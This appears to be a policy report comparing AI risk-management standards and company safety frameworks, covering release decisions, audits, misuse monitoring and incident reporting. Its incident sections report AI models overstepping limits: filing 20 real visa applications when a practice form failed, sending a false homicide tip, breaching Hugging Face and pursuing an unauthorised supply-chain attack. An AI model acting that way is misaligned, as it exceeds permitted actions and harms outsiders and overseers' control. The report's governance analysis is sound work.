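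The documents differ on who decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, while ISO 31000 and NIST leave the limit to the organisation. Under Practices 5.2 and 5.3 of AI 800-1, the developer assesses the residual risk of each planned release, and modifies or delays the release if it cannot manage the risk adequately. The developer might add safeguards, take more time to improve its estimate, or give fewer people access. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after a release. It suggests a larger margin when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain.

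### Go/no-go decisions and staged release

In the Berkeley Profile, Barrett and colleagues recommend a go/no-go decision before each major stage of, or investment in, development or deployment. These decisions start long before release, because a company can cancel a training run more easily before it has paid for the computers than after it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. At each decision, the developer should check or update its other high-priority steps, including its risk tolerances and its search for severe impacts. The developer should also record which safeguards it considered and why it chose the ones it did.

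The Profile's methods for reducing risk include scaling up in small steps and releasing the model in stages. NIST gives the example of letting cybersecurity professionals use a model to fix bugs before everyone else gets it. Staged release also lets the developer see how the model performs in real use. It shows less about misuse, because carefully chosen early users are likely to behave much better than criminals who get access later.

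Signatories to the EU Code may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks. Their safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them. The Code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and giving access in stages.

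### What companies promise when safeguards fall short

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the 2025 versions of the other four frameworks.

| Framework | If safeguards are inadequate | How other developers affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Must delay its most capable models in two situations described below, and may pause in others | Whether it must delay depends on competitors' progress and safeguards |
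| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework Version 2 | Doesn't deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and also requires safeguards during development for a "Critical" one | May relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Makes a model that reaches a threshold generally available only after judging the case for its safety adequate | May make its adoption of the framework depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
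| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Pauses development and deployment until it can sufficiently mitigate the risk | Measures how much a model adds to the tools already available |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Doesn't release a "high" risk model until it has reduced the risk, and stops developing a "critical" one if it cannot | Sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack |

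Like the standards, all five have the company consider safeguards before deciding on release. But these rules, like the thresholds, use undefined terms such as "sufficiently" and "adequate", so a company may decide that the required safeguards are in place without estimating how much risk remains.

Anthropic now comes closest to the procedure in the standards. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. But its policy sets no fixed level of remaining risk at which Anthropic must stop.

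Microsoft's and Meta's rules look the firmest, but both have the problem of the moving baseline. Once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, either company could release its own without invoking an exception.

### The dispute over competitor clauses

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

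Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with narrower ones. As of version 3.4, the two duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which can replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or contribute to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
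- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

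The effect of one company's pause depends on how the others respond. Suppose three developers each create a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%. If its customers and researchers move to the other two and raise the risk from each to 1.6%, the total rises to about 3.2%. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the pause increases the others' risk by more than it removes, and the policy includes no estimate of that effect.

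Neither duty to delay in the new commitments covers the most worrying case, where several companies are close together and one has poor safeguards. This case is worrying because it is when competition is most likely to make everyone careless. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has enough evidence that a duty applies, and admits that it often won't have enough information. If every developer had such a clause, each could cite the others as its reason to continue.

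Some defenders of the change never expected companies to pause on their own. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that their earlier work on conditional commitments had presented government policy as the way to bring about change, and had generally discussed "escape clauses". On this view, a company should tell regulators honestly what it would take to be safe instead of making a promise it would break under pressure. Anthropic's policy has some safeguards against abuse of the clause. If the company relies on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must disclose this in its Risk Report, compare its safeguards with theirs, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and an independent trust must also approve the report.

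The policy allows Anthropic to be more cautious than it requires, and the company did so in November 2026. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

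This is some evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise, even in close competition. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so caution did not obviously alarm investors. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time, and a few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than waiting indefinitely for adequate safeguards.

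Anthropic's chief executive also gives a reason to think that a unilateral pause could influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies copy one another's responsible practices when these attract staff and customers. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Such a law would hold every developer it covered to much the same rule that Anthropic has dropped for itself.

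### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up many of its safeguards. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor requests, block answers or close accounts. They can also modify the model, for example to make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. NIST notes that once weights are widely available, developers have very limited options for withdrawing the model or stopping others from sharing and changing it.

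Mistakes therefore last longer when anyone can download the model. Suppose testers miss an ability that criminals use to steal $1 million a month, and the developer discovers the problem after three months. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model and limit the loss to $3 million. If anyone can download the model, the thefts may continue until defences improve. If that takes three years, the loss would be $36 million.

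For such a model, the developer should assume when judging the risk that some users will remove its safeguards. NIST advises red teams to consider every level of access an attacker might have, including direct access to the weights. The EU Code requires safeguards that suit the way a company distributes its model and that withstand attempts to undo them through further training. A larger margin of safety also makes sense, because the developer cannot recall the model if it has underestimated the risk.

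The remaining treatments mostly apply before release or outside the model. Developers can filter the training data and use training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. They can also work with the websites that host models to deal with versions intended for misuse, and help improve defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

NIST suggests that developers consider offering a model through their own servers before publishing its weights. This lets them see how people use the model while they can still withdraw it. But developers who run filters during this period will learn less about what people would do with the unprotected model, so they also need tests in which skilled people work directly with the weights.

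## Responsibility, monitoring and disclosure

Someone in the company has to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and someone else should check how they reached that decision. After release, the company has to watch how people use the model and tell outsiders what it learns.

### Who manages risk and who oversees it

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing that work. At the swimming pool, the manager would be accountable for fitting the couplings that keep acid out of the bleach tank. If the town owns the pool, the oversight body might be a council committee. The committee should ask for the inspection records and notice if inspections have stopped, but it wouldn't choose the couplings.

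A manager who is responsible for both a model's launch date and its safety has a reason to interpret an unclear test result as favourable. The standards still leave the launch decision with management, so that the people who set the organisation's priorities know the risks. An oversight body with less at stake in the launch can ask management for the evidence. A company's board only partly solves the problem, because directors also answer to shareholders who may profit from an early release.

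Ziosi and colleagues found that the 2025 company frameworks usually gave responsibility to a named officer or group. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether certain measures were sufficient, and shared plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversaw its work. Microsoft relied on its executive officers and Google on an AGI Safety Council. Only some of the frameworks clearly separated management from oversight. Anthropic's current policy requires the board and the trust to approve some Risk Reports, which is a stronger check than only sharing the reports with them.

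The right way to divide responsibility for managing risk probably depends on the company. Frontier AI is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, so their directors can give it much of their attention, while directors at Google, Microsoft and Meta also oversee many other products. There is little guidance on how to account for these differences, or on how to divide responsibility within a company that both develops a model and builds products on it.

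Risk management standards also stress that the people responsible need enough resources, which most company frameworks address vaguely or not at all. A safety group that can block a release has little real power if it lacks the staff and time to review the test results. By contrast, the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to provide appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

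The frameworks are also weak on continual improvement. Most have a section on future revisions, but under the standards an organisation should keep improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its risk management. A company can revise its framework by adding a capability threshold without finding out whether the framework is effective. To find that out, it would have to check something like how many dangerous abilities its tests missed last year.

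### Internal audit

A board that hears about safety only from management can't easily tell whether management is right. Many organisations deal with this through internal audit, a department that examines whether the organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board. Internal audit is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI developers could adopt it.

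Developers already hire outsiders to test particular models and safeguards, but Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing similar assurance about a company's governance as a whole, or about whether it followed its own safety framework. They distinguish three levels at which auditors could work. The questions in the table are examples.

| What auditors examine | Example of a question | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
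|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its filters reliably block dangerous answers? | Quickly, because people keep finding new ways round the filters | High |
| The systems around it | Would the company notice an employee copying the weights? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety committee actually stop a release? | Slowest | Low |

Model audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They also don't test whether a thief could steal the weights. Governance audits are inexpensive and their findings stay valid for longer, but a company with excellent committees can still have a filter that fails. Auditing all three levels costs the most, but makes it more likely that one audit will catch what another misses.

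The company also has to decide whom to employ as auditors. Internal auditors keep sensitive information inside the company, but they depend on the company for their salaries. An outside firm looks more independent, but hiring one gives more outsiders access to the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff brings in outside specialists and controls how much each of them sees.

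Annual audits may be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company releasing at that pace would launch three models between annual audits. Auditing everything every month would take time from the safety staff whose work the audit is meant to support. A sensible compromise is to audit governance once a year and fast-changing safeguards more often.

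Auditors' access involves a similar compromise. An auditor can confirm from policies and organisation charts that the company requires two people to approve access to the weights, but needs interviews and access logs to find out whether employees follow the rule. Each auditor with this further access could also leak information or have their account hacked. Companies could reduce this danger by limiting how long auditors have access, or by having them work in a secure environment from which they can't remove data.

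These design choices are reasoned, but there are no results yet from an AI company that has tried them. An audit also does little good if the board ignores it. The EU Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can give this work to an internal audit department or choose another arrangement.

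### Monitoring for misuse and responding to it

Objective 6 of AI 800-1 calls for developers to monitor each channel through which people get the model, while protecting users' privacy. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated scans and having people check what the scans find.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of these are serious attempts at misuse. A scan flags 90 of the 100, but also 0.1% of the innocent conversations, or about 10,000. If staff spend five minutes on each flagged conversation, the company needs about 105 people working eight hours a day, and fewer than one in 100 of the conversations they read will involve misuse. If the company adds a slower automated check that keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, staff have 181 conversations a day to read, about 100 of them innocent. Two people can read that many, but the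 company misses 19 attempts at misuse instead of 10.

The developer should regularly test how well it detects misuse, for example by having a red team try to misuse the model unnoticed. If other companies distribute the model, the developer should ask them to monitor for misuse and share what they find. This matters most for models that anyone can download. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-4, covers the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment.

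NIST recommends that developers decide in advance who will respond to misuse, plan for plausible new kinds of misuse, and consider drills for urgent cases. A drill might reveal, for instance, that the only engineer who can switch off a feature is away. If a developer can't withdraw a model, it should plan how misuse of that model will affect its decisions about the next one.

Much of the remaining advice is about getting information from people outside the monitoring team. Developers should protect and reward people who report problems, and respond promptly to concerns from employees, contractors and the public. They should publish a policy explaining how to report flaws and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow it in good faith. Without that promise, a researcher who finds a way around a filter might not report it, because finding it probably meant breaking the terms of service.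 NIST also recommends paying for reports of flaws, and suggests giving vetted researchers access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

Company frameworks go further than the general ISO standards on some of these points. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards rarely include outside testing, whereas OpenAI's framework provides for third-party evaluations and stress tests. Companies differ in when they involve outsiders and how much they let them do. Asking a biologist to comment on a test plan, for example, does not amount to independent testing of the model.

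Several companies also have channels for employees to report violations of the framework. Microsoft uses its channels for serious incidents too, and Anthropic's security standard called for incident reporting procedures. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address reporting serious incidents. This is a large omission for frontier AI, because an accident at one company may be the best warning that others get.

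### Publishing what the company does

Objective 7 of AI 800-1 asks developers to publish regular transparency reports, for example with each major version of a model. A report should cover how the developer tested the model and what it found, which safeguards apply in each distribution channel, and how the developer makes decisions about risk. It should also include relevant information about the training data and advice for companies that build products on the model.

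NIST says developers should give as much detail about tests as they can without endangering the public, and as much about safeguards as they can without making them ineffective. For example, a developer could report that a filter stopped 98% of a red team's attempts to get help with chemical weapons, but publishing the 2% that succeeded would give attackers instructions.

Developers should share more detail, including their threat profiles, with other developers and companies in the supply chain where appropriate. If one company has worked out how a fraud ring would use a model, others don't have to repeat that work. NIST notes that a threat profile may contain classified or highly sensitive information, so developers need to weigh how much to share and with whom.

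These limits are reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether a redacted paragraph would help terrorists or embarrass the company. OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise information to protect its intellectual property as well as security. Ziosi and colleagues recommend clear rules for redactions.

The EU Code partly solves the problem by separating what regulators see from what the public sees. Signatories write a model report that describes the model, their assessment of its systemic risks, the safeguards, and their reasons for going ahead. They normally give it to the EU's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market, and redact it only where national security law requires. They update the report when they have reason to think their justification no longer holds. They publish a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out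 commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard. A regulator with enough experts to read the reports can therefore check the reasoning behind a release without making public the details that would help attackers. A later section covers whether companies' reports are accurate.

### Reporting incidents

NIST's AI 800-1 leaves developers to define which misuse incidents they will report. They should put verified reports in a standard format and share them with incident databases and other developers. The EU Code is stricter and sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities, which run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

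| What the incident led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document divides incident readiness and response into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

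The practices concern "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a criminal tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions aren't the primary cause of a control incident. The practices therefore deal with largely different dangers from AI 800-1, which focuses on misuse.

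An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows why the definition matters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A reporting rule that required serious harm would probably not have covered this incident, which closely fits the agencies' definition.

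The reporting stage has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the document provides channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near-misses. A near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as an agent trying to email a stranger and failing only because the address was wrong. The three agencies also advise each company to set up channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents to the company.

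These audiences need different information at different times. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The police needed to know as soon as possible that the tip was false, so that detectives would not spend time on it. A federal agency could compare the case with cases at other companies, and Anthropic could wait to publish an account until it understood the cause.

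Anthropic detected the Philadelphia incident in late September and notified the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew what had happened. Better monitoring could have shortened it by two months, while a deadline like the EU's, which starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, would have shortened it by a few days at most.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, uses an incident in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to show other gaps. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI recommends that governments make companies report near-misses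 and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious ones.

Near-misses are worth reporting because they are usually more common than accidents. If one of every 50 escapes from a test environment causes real damage, an industry that reports only the damage can study one failure in 50. But reporting near-misses would mean far more reports for companies to file, and regulators would need a way to find the important ones.

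Companies also have a reason to keep reports vague. A candid account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed could help prevent the next incident, but Hoefer points out that it could also help someone suing or prosecuting the company. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early and honest reporting. These arrangements would need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for a reckless decision by reporting it.

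It can also be unclear who should report an incident. If an online shop's refund agent runs on another company's model and sends money to strangers, the shop has the payment records and the developer knows how the model works. Each might expect the other to tell the authorities. More than 400 people discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists tasks for future work, including clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

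### Risks that arise before release

Both of Anthropic's incidents happened during testing. On 12 October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote that recent progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Later that month, the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

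This is a problem for standards that place their main checks at release. Three of the seven objectives in AI 800-1 centre on deployment, and the EU's model report is due when the model reaches the market. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to work on the company's own software from February and releases it in June. By then, the model has had four months when it could delete data, copy itself or attack another company's computers. If the company keeps the model for its own use, the release checks may never take place.

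Parts of the existing documents apply earlier, including NIST's advice on forecasting and theft and the Berkeley Profile's go/no-go decisions. The EU Code's duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. The October practices come closest to filling the gap because they are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with limited human supervision, but they are voluntary and concentrate on incidents.

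A standard for development would need to require checks at other points, such as the start of a large training run or the first time a model gets access to the company's internal systems. Gomez and colleagues warn that model audits may be infeasible when an unreleased model changes rapidly. Audits of the surrounding systems may be more practical, because an auditor doesn't have to retest each version of the model to check who gives an agent access and whether anyone reads its logs.

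The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with industry on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute does not want to impose requirements on developers, but British MPs appear to want firmer rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers among the gaps it identifies. Whistleblowers matter more for unreleased models because employees may be the only people able to notice a problem.

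## What the public consultations disputed

NIST asked the public to comment on both drafts of AI 800-1, from July 2024 and January 2025. The letters contain each group's requests, and comparing the drafts shows which ones NIST met. It is harder to tell whether a particular letter caused a change, because several groups often asked for the same thing, sometimes for opposite reasons.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

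The 2024 draft covered only deliberate misuse. The main text excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact), and an endnote excluded accidental harm to public safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with losing control of advanced AI, acknowledged this focus in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but noted the need for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Scholars at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and two other Stanford centres also asked for guidance on risks other than misuse.

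A practical argument for the narrow scope is that threat profiles start with a malicious actor, so NIST would have needed a different method to cover accidents. But a developer could follow all seven objectives and still have no plan for an agent that deletes a customer's records by mistake.

NIST kept the exclusion in 2025 and removed "aid deception and obfuscation" from the opening list of ways to misuse a model. The new appendix on chemical and biological misuse is broader than the rest of the document, since it suggests that organisations may also assess unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. NIST has since addressed accidents in other projects. Its November 2026 report on incident management covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse, and the three-agency practices of October 2026 deal with agents that act without instructions.

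Commenters also disputed which models the guidelines should cover. Five researchers at GovAI, writing in their own names, pointed out that developers might not know whether their models met the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 180 publicly released models met its requirements on size and training method, or about 120 excluding narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few, if any, of these models posed serious risks, but expected some companies to be overly cautious.

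They suggested that NIST keep some ambiguity, because nobody knows exactly which models are dangerous, but give examples of models that would and would not be covered. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would probably be covered, while one that handles only images probably would not. They also wanted NIST to say that parts of the guidelines might suit biological design tools, which can be dangerous without being general-purpose. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that often favours lighter regulation, objected to the dual-use classification itself and asked for an approach focused on harms.

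NIST kept the executive order's definition and gave no computing threshold. A developer with a mid-sized model therefore still has to decide for itself whether the model performs well enough at dangerous tasks to meet that definition.

### Marginal risk

Many groups that defended open models wanted NIST to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency in the Commerce Department, had already recommended this approach in a July 2024 report, to avoid treating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, cited that report in its letter (SIIA (2024)).

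TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, complained that the draft told open-source developers to add safeguards without regard to comparable risks from other technology, and that it "ignores the benefits of open source altogether".

The first complaint was only partly fair. In the 2024 draft, NIST already told developers to compare the help a model gives criminals with the help they could get elsewhere, including from other models. But this advice appeared in only one recommendation, about impact, and did not use the term "marginal risk", so it was easy to miss. The 2025 draft makes the comparison part of its scope, so the whole document now applies to the additional or novel risk that a model introduces.

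Despite the complaint about benefits, NIST removed its recommendation on weighing them in 2025. The 2024 draft did not discuss the particular benefits of open models, but it told developers to weigh a model's potential benefits against its risks when setting their limits. NIST now recommends that developers consider the costs and benefits of *safeguards*, and it mentions the benefits of the model itself only in a parenthesis about risk tolerance. TechFreedom had asked NIST to adopt the NTIA's analysis of marginal risk and benefit. NIST's text moved closer to that analysis on marginal risk but further from it on benefit.

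The 2025 draft doesn't set a date for the baseline, so risk could still rise through many small increases, each acceptable when compared with the previous model.

### Open-weight models

Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source software, argued that the 2024 draft assumed a developer with central control over its model. But in an open-source project, volunteers in several countries may each change and redistribute the model. Mozilla also thought the practices burdened all developers except a handful of very large companies.

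A research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, said the draft treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought" and that open developers could not comply with several of its recommendations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was also concerned about the draft's effect on open-source development.

SIIA made the most specific objection, which was to Objective 5 of the 2024 draft. Objective 5 said developers should increase access to a model only when they had adequately managed the misuse risk, which meant at least keeping the risk within their own tolerance. SIIA argued that in practice people would expect developers to reduce the chance of harm to zero, and that developers of open models have less control over how people use their models.

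The draft did not require zero risk. Developers could set their own risk tolerance, and a developer of open models could have set a high one. But SIIA was right that the objective would be harder to meet for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it, and rewording the guidelines does not remove that difficulty.

Schuett and colleagues agreed that open developers need different treatment, but wanted some of it to be stricter. They recognised that open models support research, outside oversight and decentralised control. They also thought developers should consider alternatives to open release, assess a highly capable model more extensively before publishing it, and withhold any model more capable than all existing ones.

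The Stanford scholars wanted open release to continue unless there was evidence of marginal risk. If a developer had built the world's most capable model and its tests for dangerous abilities were inconclusive, the Stanford rule, taken literally, would let it publish the weights, while the GovAI researchers would have it wait. A better definition of marginal risk would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what to do when the risk is unknown.

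NIST did not choose between them. In its announcement of the 2025 draft, NIST said it had updated the guidelines to make them proportionate and useful for open developers. The main changes are these:

- Objective 5 now tells developers to base deployment decisions on how well the available safeguards work, and no longer says "only when".
- The scope section adds that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, which was one of Mozilla's concerns.
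- The list of safeguards now includes the advice on running a model in-house before publishing its weights, and on working with hosting sites.

NIST also deleted advice that developers of open models might have used. The 2024 draft suggested that developers consider other ways to look for patterns of misuse when criminals can run a model on their own computers. The new draft instead recommends, in general terms, working with other companies, researchers and the police to track incidents.

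The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The draft did change in ways the alliance would welcome, but Mozilla, SIIA, TechFreedom and the Stanford scholars had each argued for some of the same changes, so the alliance's letter may have made little difference by itself.

### Duties for other companies

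Companies other than the developer can also prevent misuse. If someone modifies an open model to write scam messages and uploads it to a hosting site, the site can remove it faster than the original developer can. The 2024 draft acknowledged that such companies mattered but said they were "not the focus".

SIIA wanted guidance for the whole chain, partly to avoid "unrealistic expectations of developers". Schuett and colleagues also wanted more guidance on the chain, but mostly to add to what developers do. They recommended that developers consider limiting how customers can modify a model, set up two-way channels for reporting misuse, and choose responsible suppliers of computing power. A responsible supplier might check the identity of customers who order very large training runs and keep records that investigators could use after an incident.

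NIST responded with a new section that suggests steps for eight groups. The table gives an example for each.

| Group | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of computing power | Protect model weights stored on their machines |
| Sites that host models | Adopt terms of service against misuse and monitor for violations |
| Companies that adapt models or build products on them | Add safeguards suited to their product |
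| App stores and similar platforms | Apply safeguards to models that people can use directly |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Help define standards for risk management |
| Academics and other researchers | Develop new safeguards and ways to measure risk |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings and enforce the law |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws |

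The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured stronger AI safety rules, welcomed this addition in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), along with several changes in line with its earlier feedback.

The section has the wider scope SIIA asked for, but it shortens the developers' own list of practices only slightly. It includes less of what the GovAI researchers wanted. It suggests that suppliers of computing power protect the weights, but does not mention checking who their customers are. Nearly every suggestion is worded as something a group "can" do, so if a hosting site and a developer each leave a dangerous model for the other to deal with, neither has clearly departed from the guidelines.

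### Practices ahead of the science

The 2024 draft began by listing tasks nobody knew how to do well, such as testing safeguards under realistic conditions, and then recommended practices that depended on those tasks. SIIA wanted NIST to supply technical guidance for every practice and to label practices "aspirational" where no guidance existed.

SIIA's main worry was that voluntary guidance would turn into law. Colorado had already written NIST's work into its AI statute, and SIIA feared that other legislatures or regulators might require practices that were not yet feasible. This gives companies a reason to ask for weaker guidelines even if they support the practices, since they can adopt stricter practices voluntarily but would find it hard to fall short of a legal requirement.

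The 2024 draft had defined every objective as "an aspirational outcome". SIIA wanted NIST to use the word "aspirational" more, but in 2025 NIST changed the phrase to "a target outcome". NIST also added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence and noted in a footnote that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve fully, in which case the practices may serve mainly to make progress towards them. These changes help a company defend itself against a strict reading, but engineers still can't tell from them which practices are ready to use.

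The new appendices are more useful for that purpose. One sets out ways to measure misuse risk, from written questions to laboratory experiments, and explains what conclusions each can support. For example, if a model does poorly on one step of an attack, that can be strong evidence that it would fail at the whole attack. Results on a task distantly related to the attack can support only rough conclusions.

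The appendix on chemical and biological misuse divides potential attackers into states and three kinds of non-state actor: organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. It suggests comparing their knowledge, time, materials and ability to use a model. According to NIST, detailed threat profiles are mainly necessary when a model may increase what malicious actors can do, and simpler comparisons are usually enough for other models. This partly meets the demand for lighter duties on less capable developers. Another appendix applies the guidelines to cyber misuse.

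Schuett and colleagues at GovAI thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide whether to release a model, an objection that led to a larger dispute about thresholds. NIST's 2024 draft told developers to set an unacceptable level of risk for each threat profile and compare their estimates with it before release. The GovAI researchers supported setting such levels but proposed using these risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. They also asked NIST to define both terms.

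NIST removed the risk thresholds and did not replace them with capability thresholds. Practice 2.1 now asks developers to match safeguards to expected capabilities. In the earlier ransomware example, a developer following the 2024 draft would have had to write down its limit of $3 million of added risk. Under the 2025 draft, it could choose its filters without stating a figure, although it should still consider its "risk tolerances". The change made the guidelines easier to follow but removed their clearest instruction to decide in advance how much risk is too much, which is the step where company frameworks are weakest.

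The researchers also proposed that developers of the most capable models write both a safety framework, of the kind companies had promised in Seoul, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write them. A company writing a safety case has to explain why its test results are good enough, rather than just confirm on a checklist that it ran the tests, which makes gaps and unsupported assumptions easier to notice. The researchers expected the first safety cases to be simple. For example, a company might argue that any model below its capability thresholds is acceptable and that its own model is below them.

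NIST adopted neither the proposal on safety cases nor the one on safety frameworks. In its 2025 draft, it asks for evidence that planned safeguards are adequate, which is one part of a safety case, and suggests aligning transparency reports with the Seoul commitments. Because NIST did not recommend safety frameworks directly, its guidelines have no formal link to the companies' own policies, and each developer has to work out how the two fit together.

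The 2025 draft closely matches some of the smaller requests. The GovAI researchers asked NIST to mention physical security alongside cybersecurity, and to say whether risk estimates should be numerical or qualitative. The draft recommends planning for physical security and considering both kinds of estimate. These specific matches are better evidence of influence than a general shift towards open models, though another letter could have made the same points.

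### Life cycle and incident reporting

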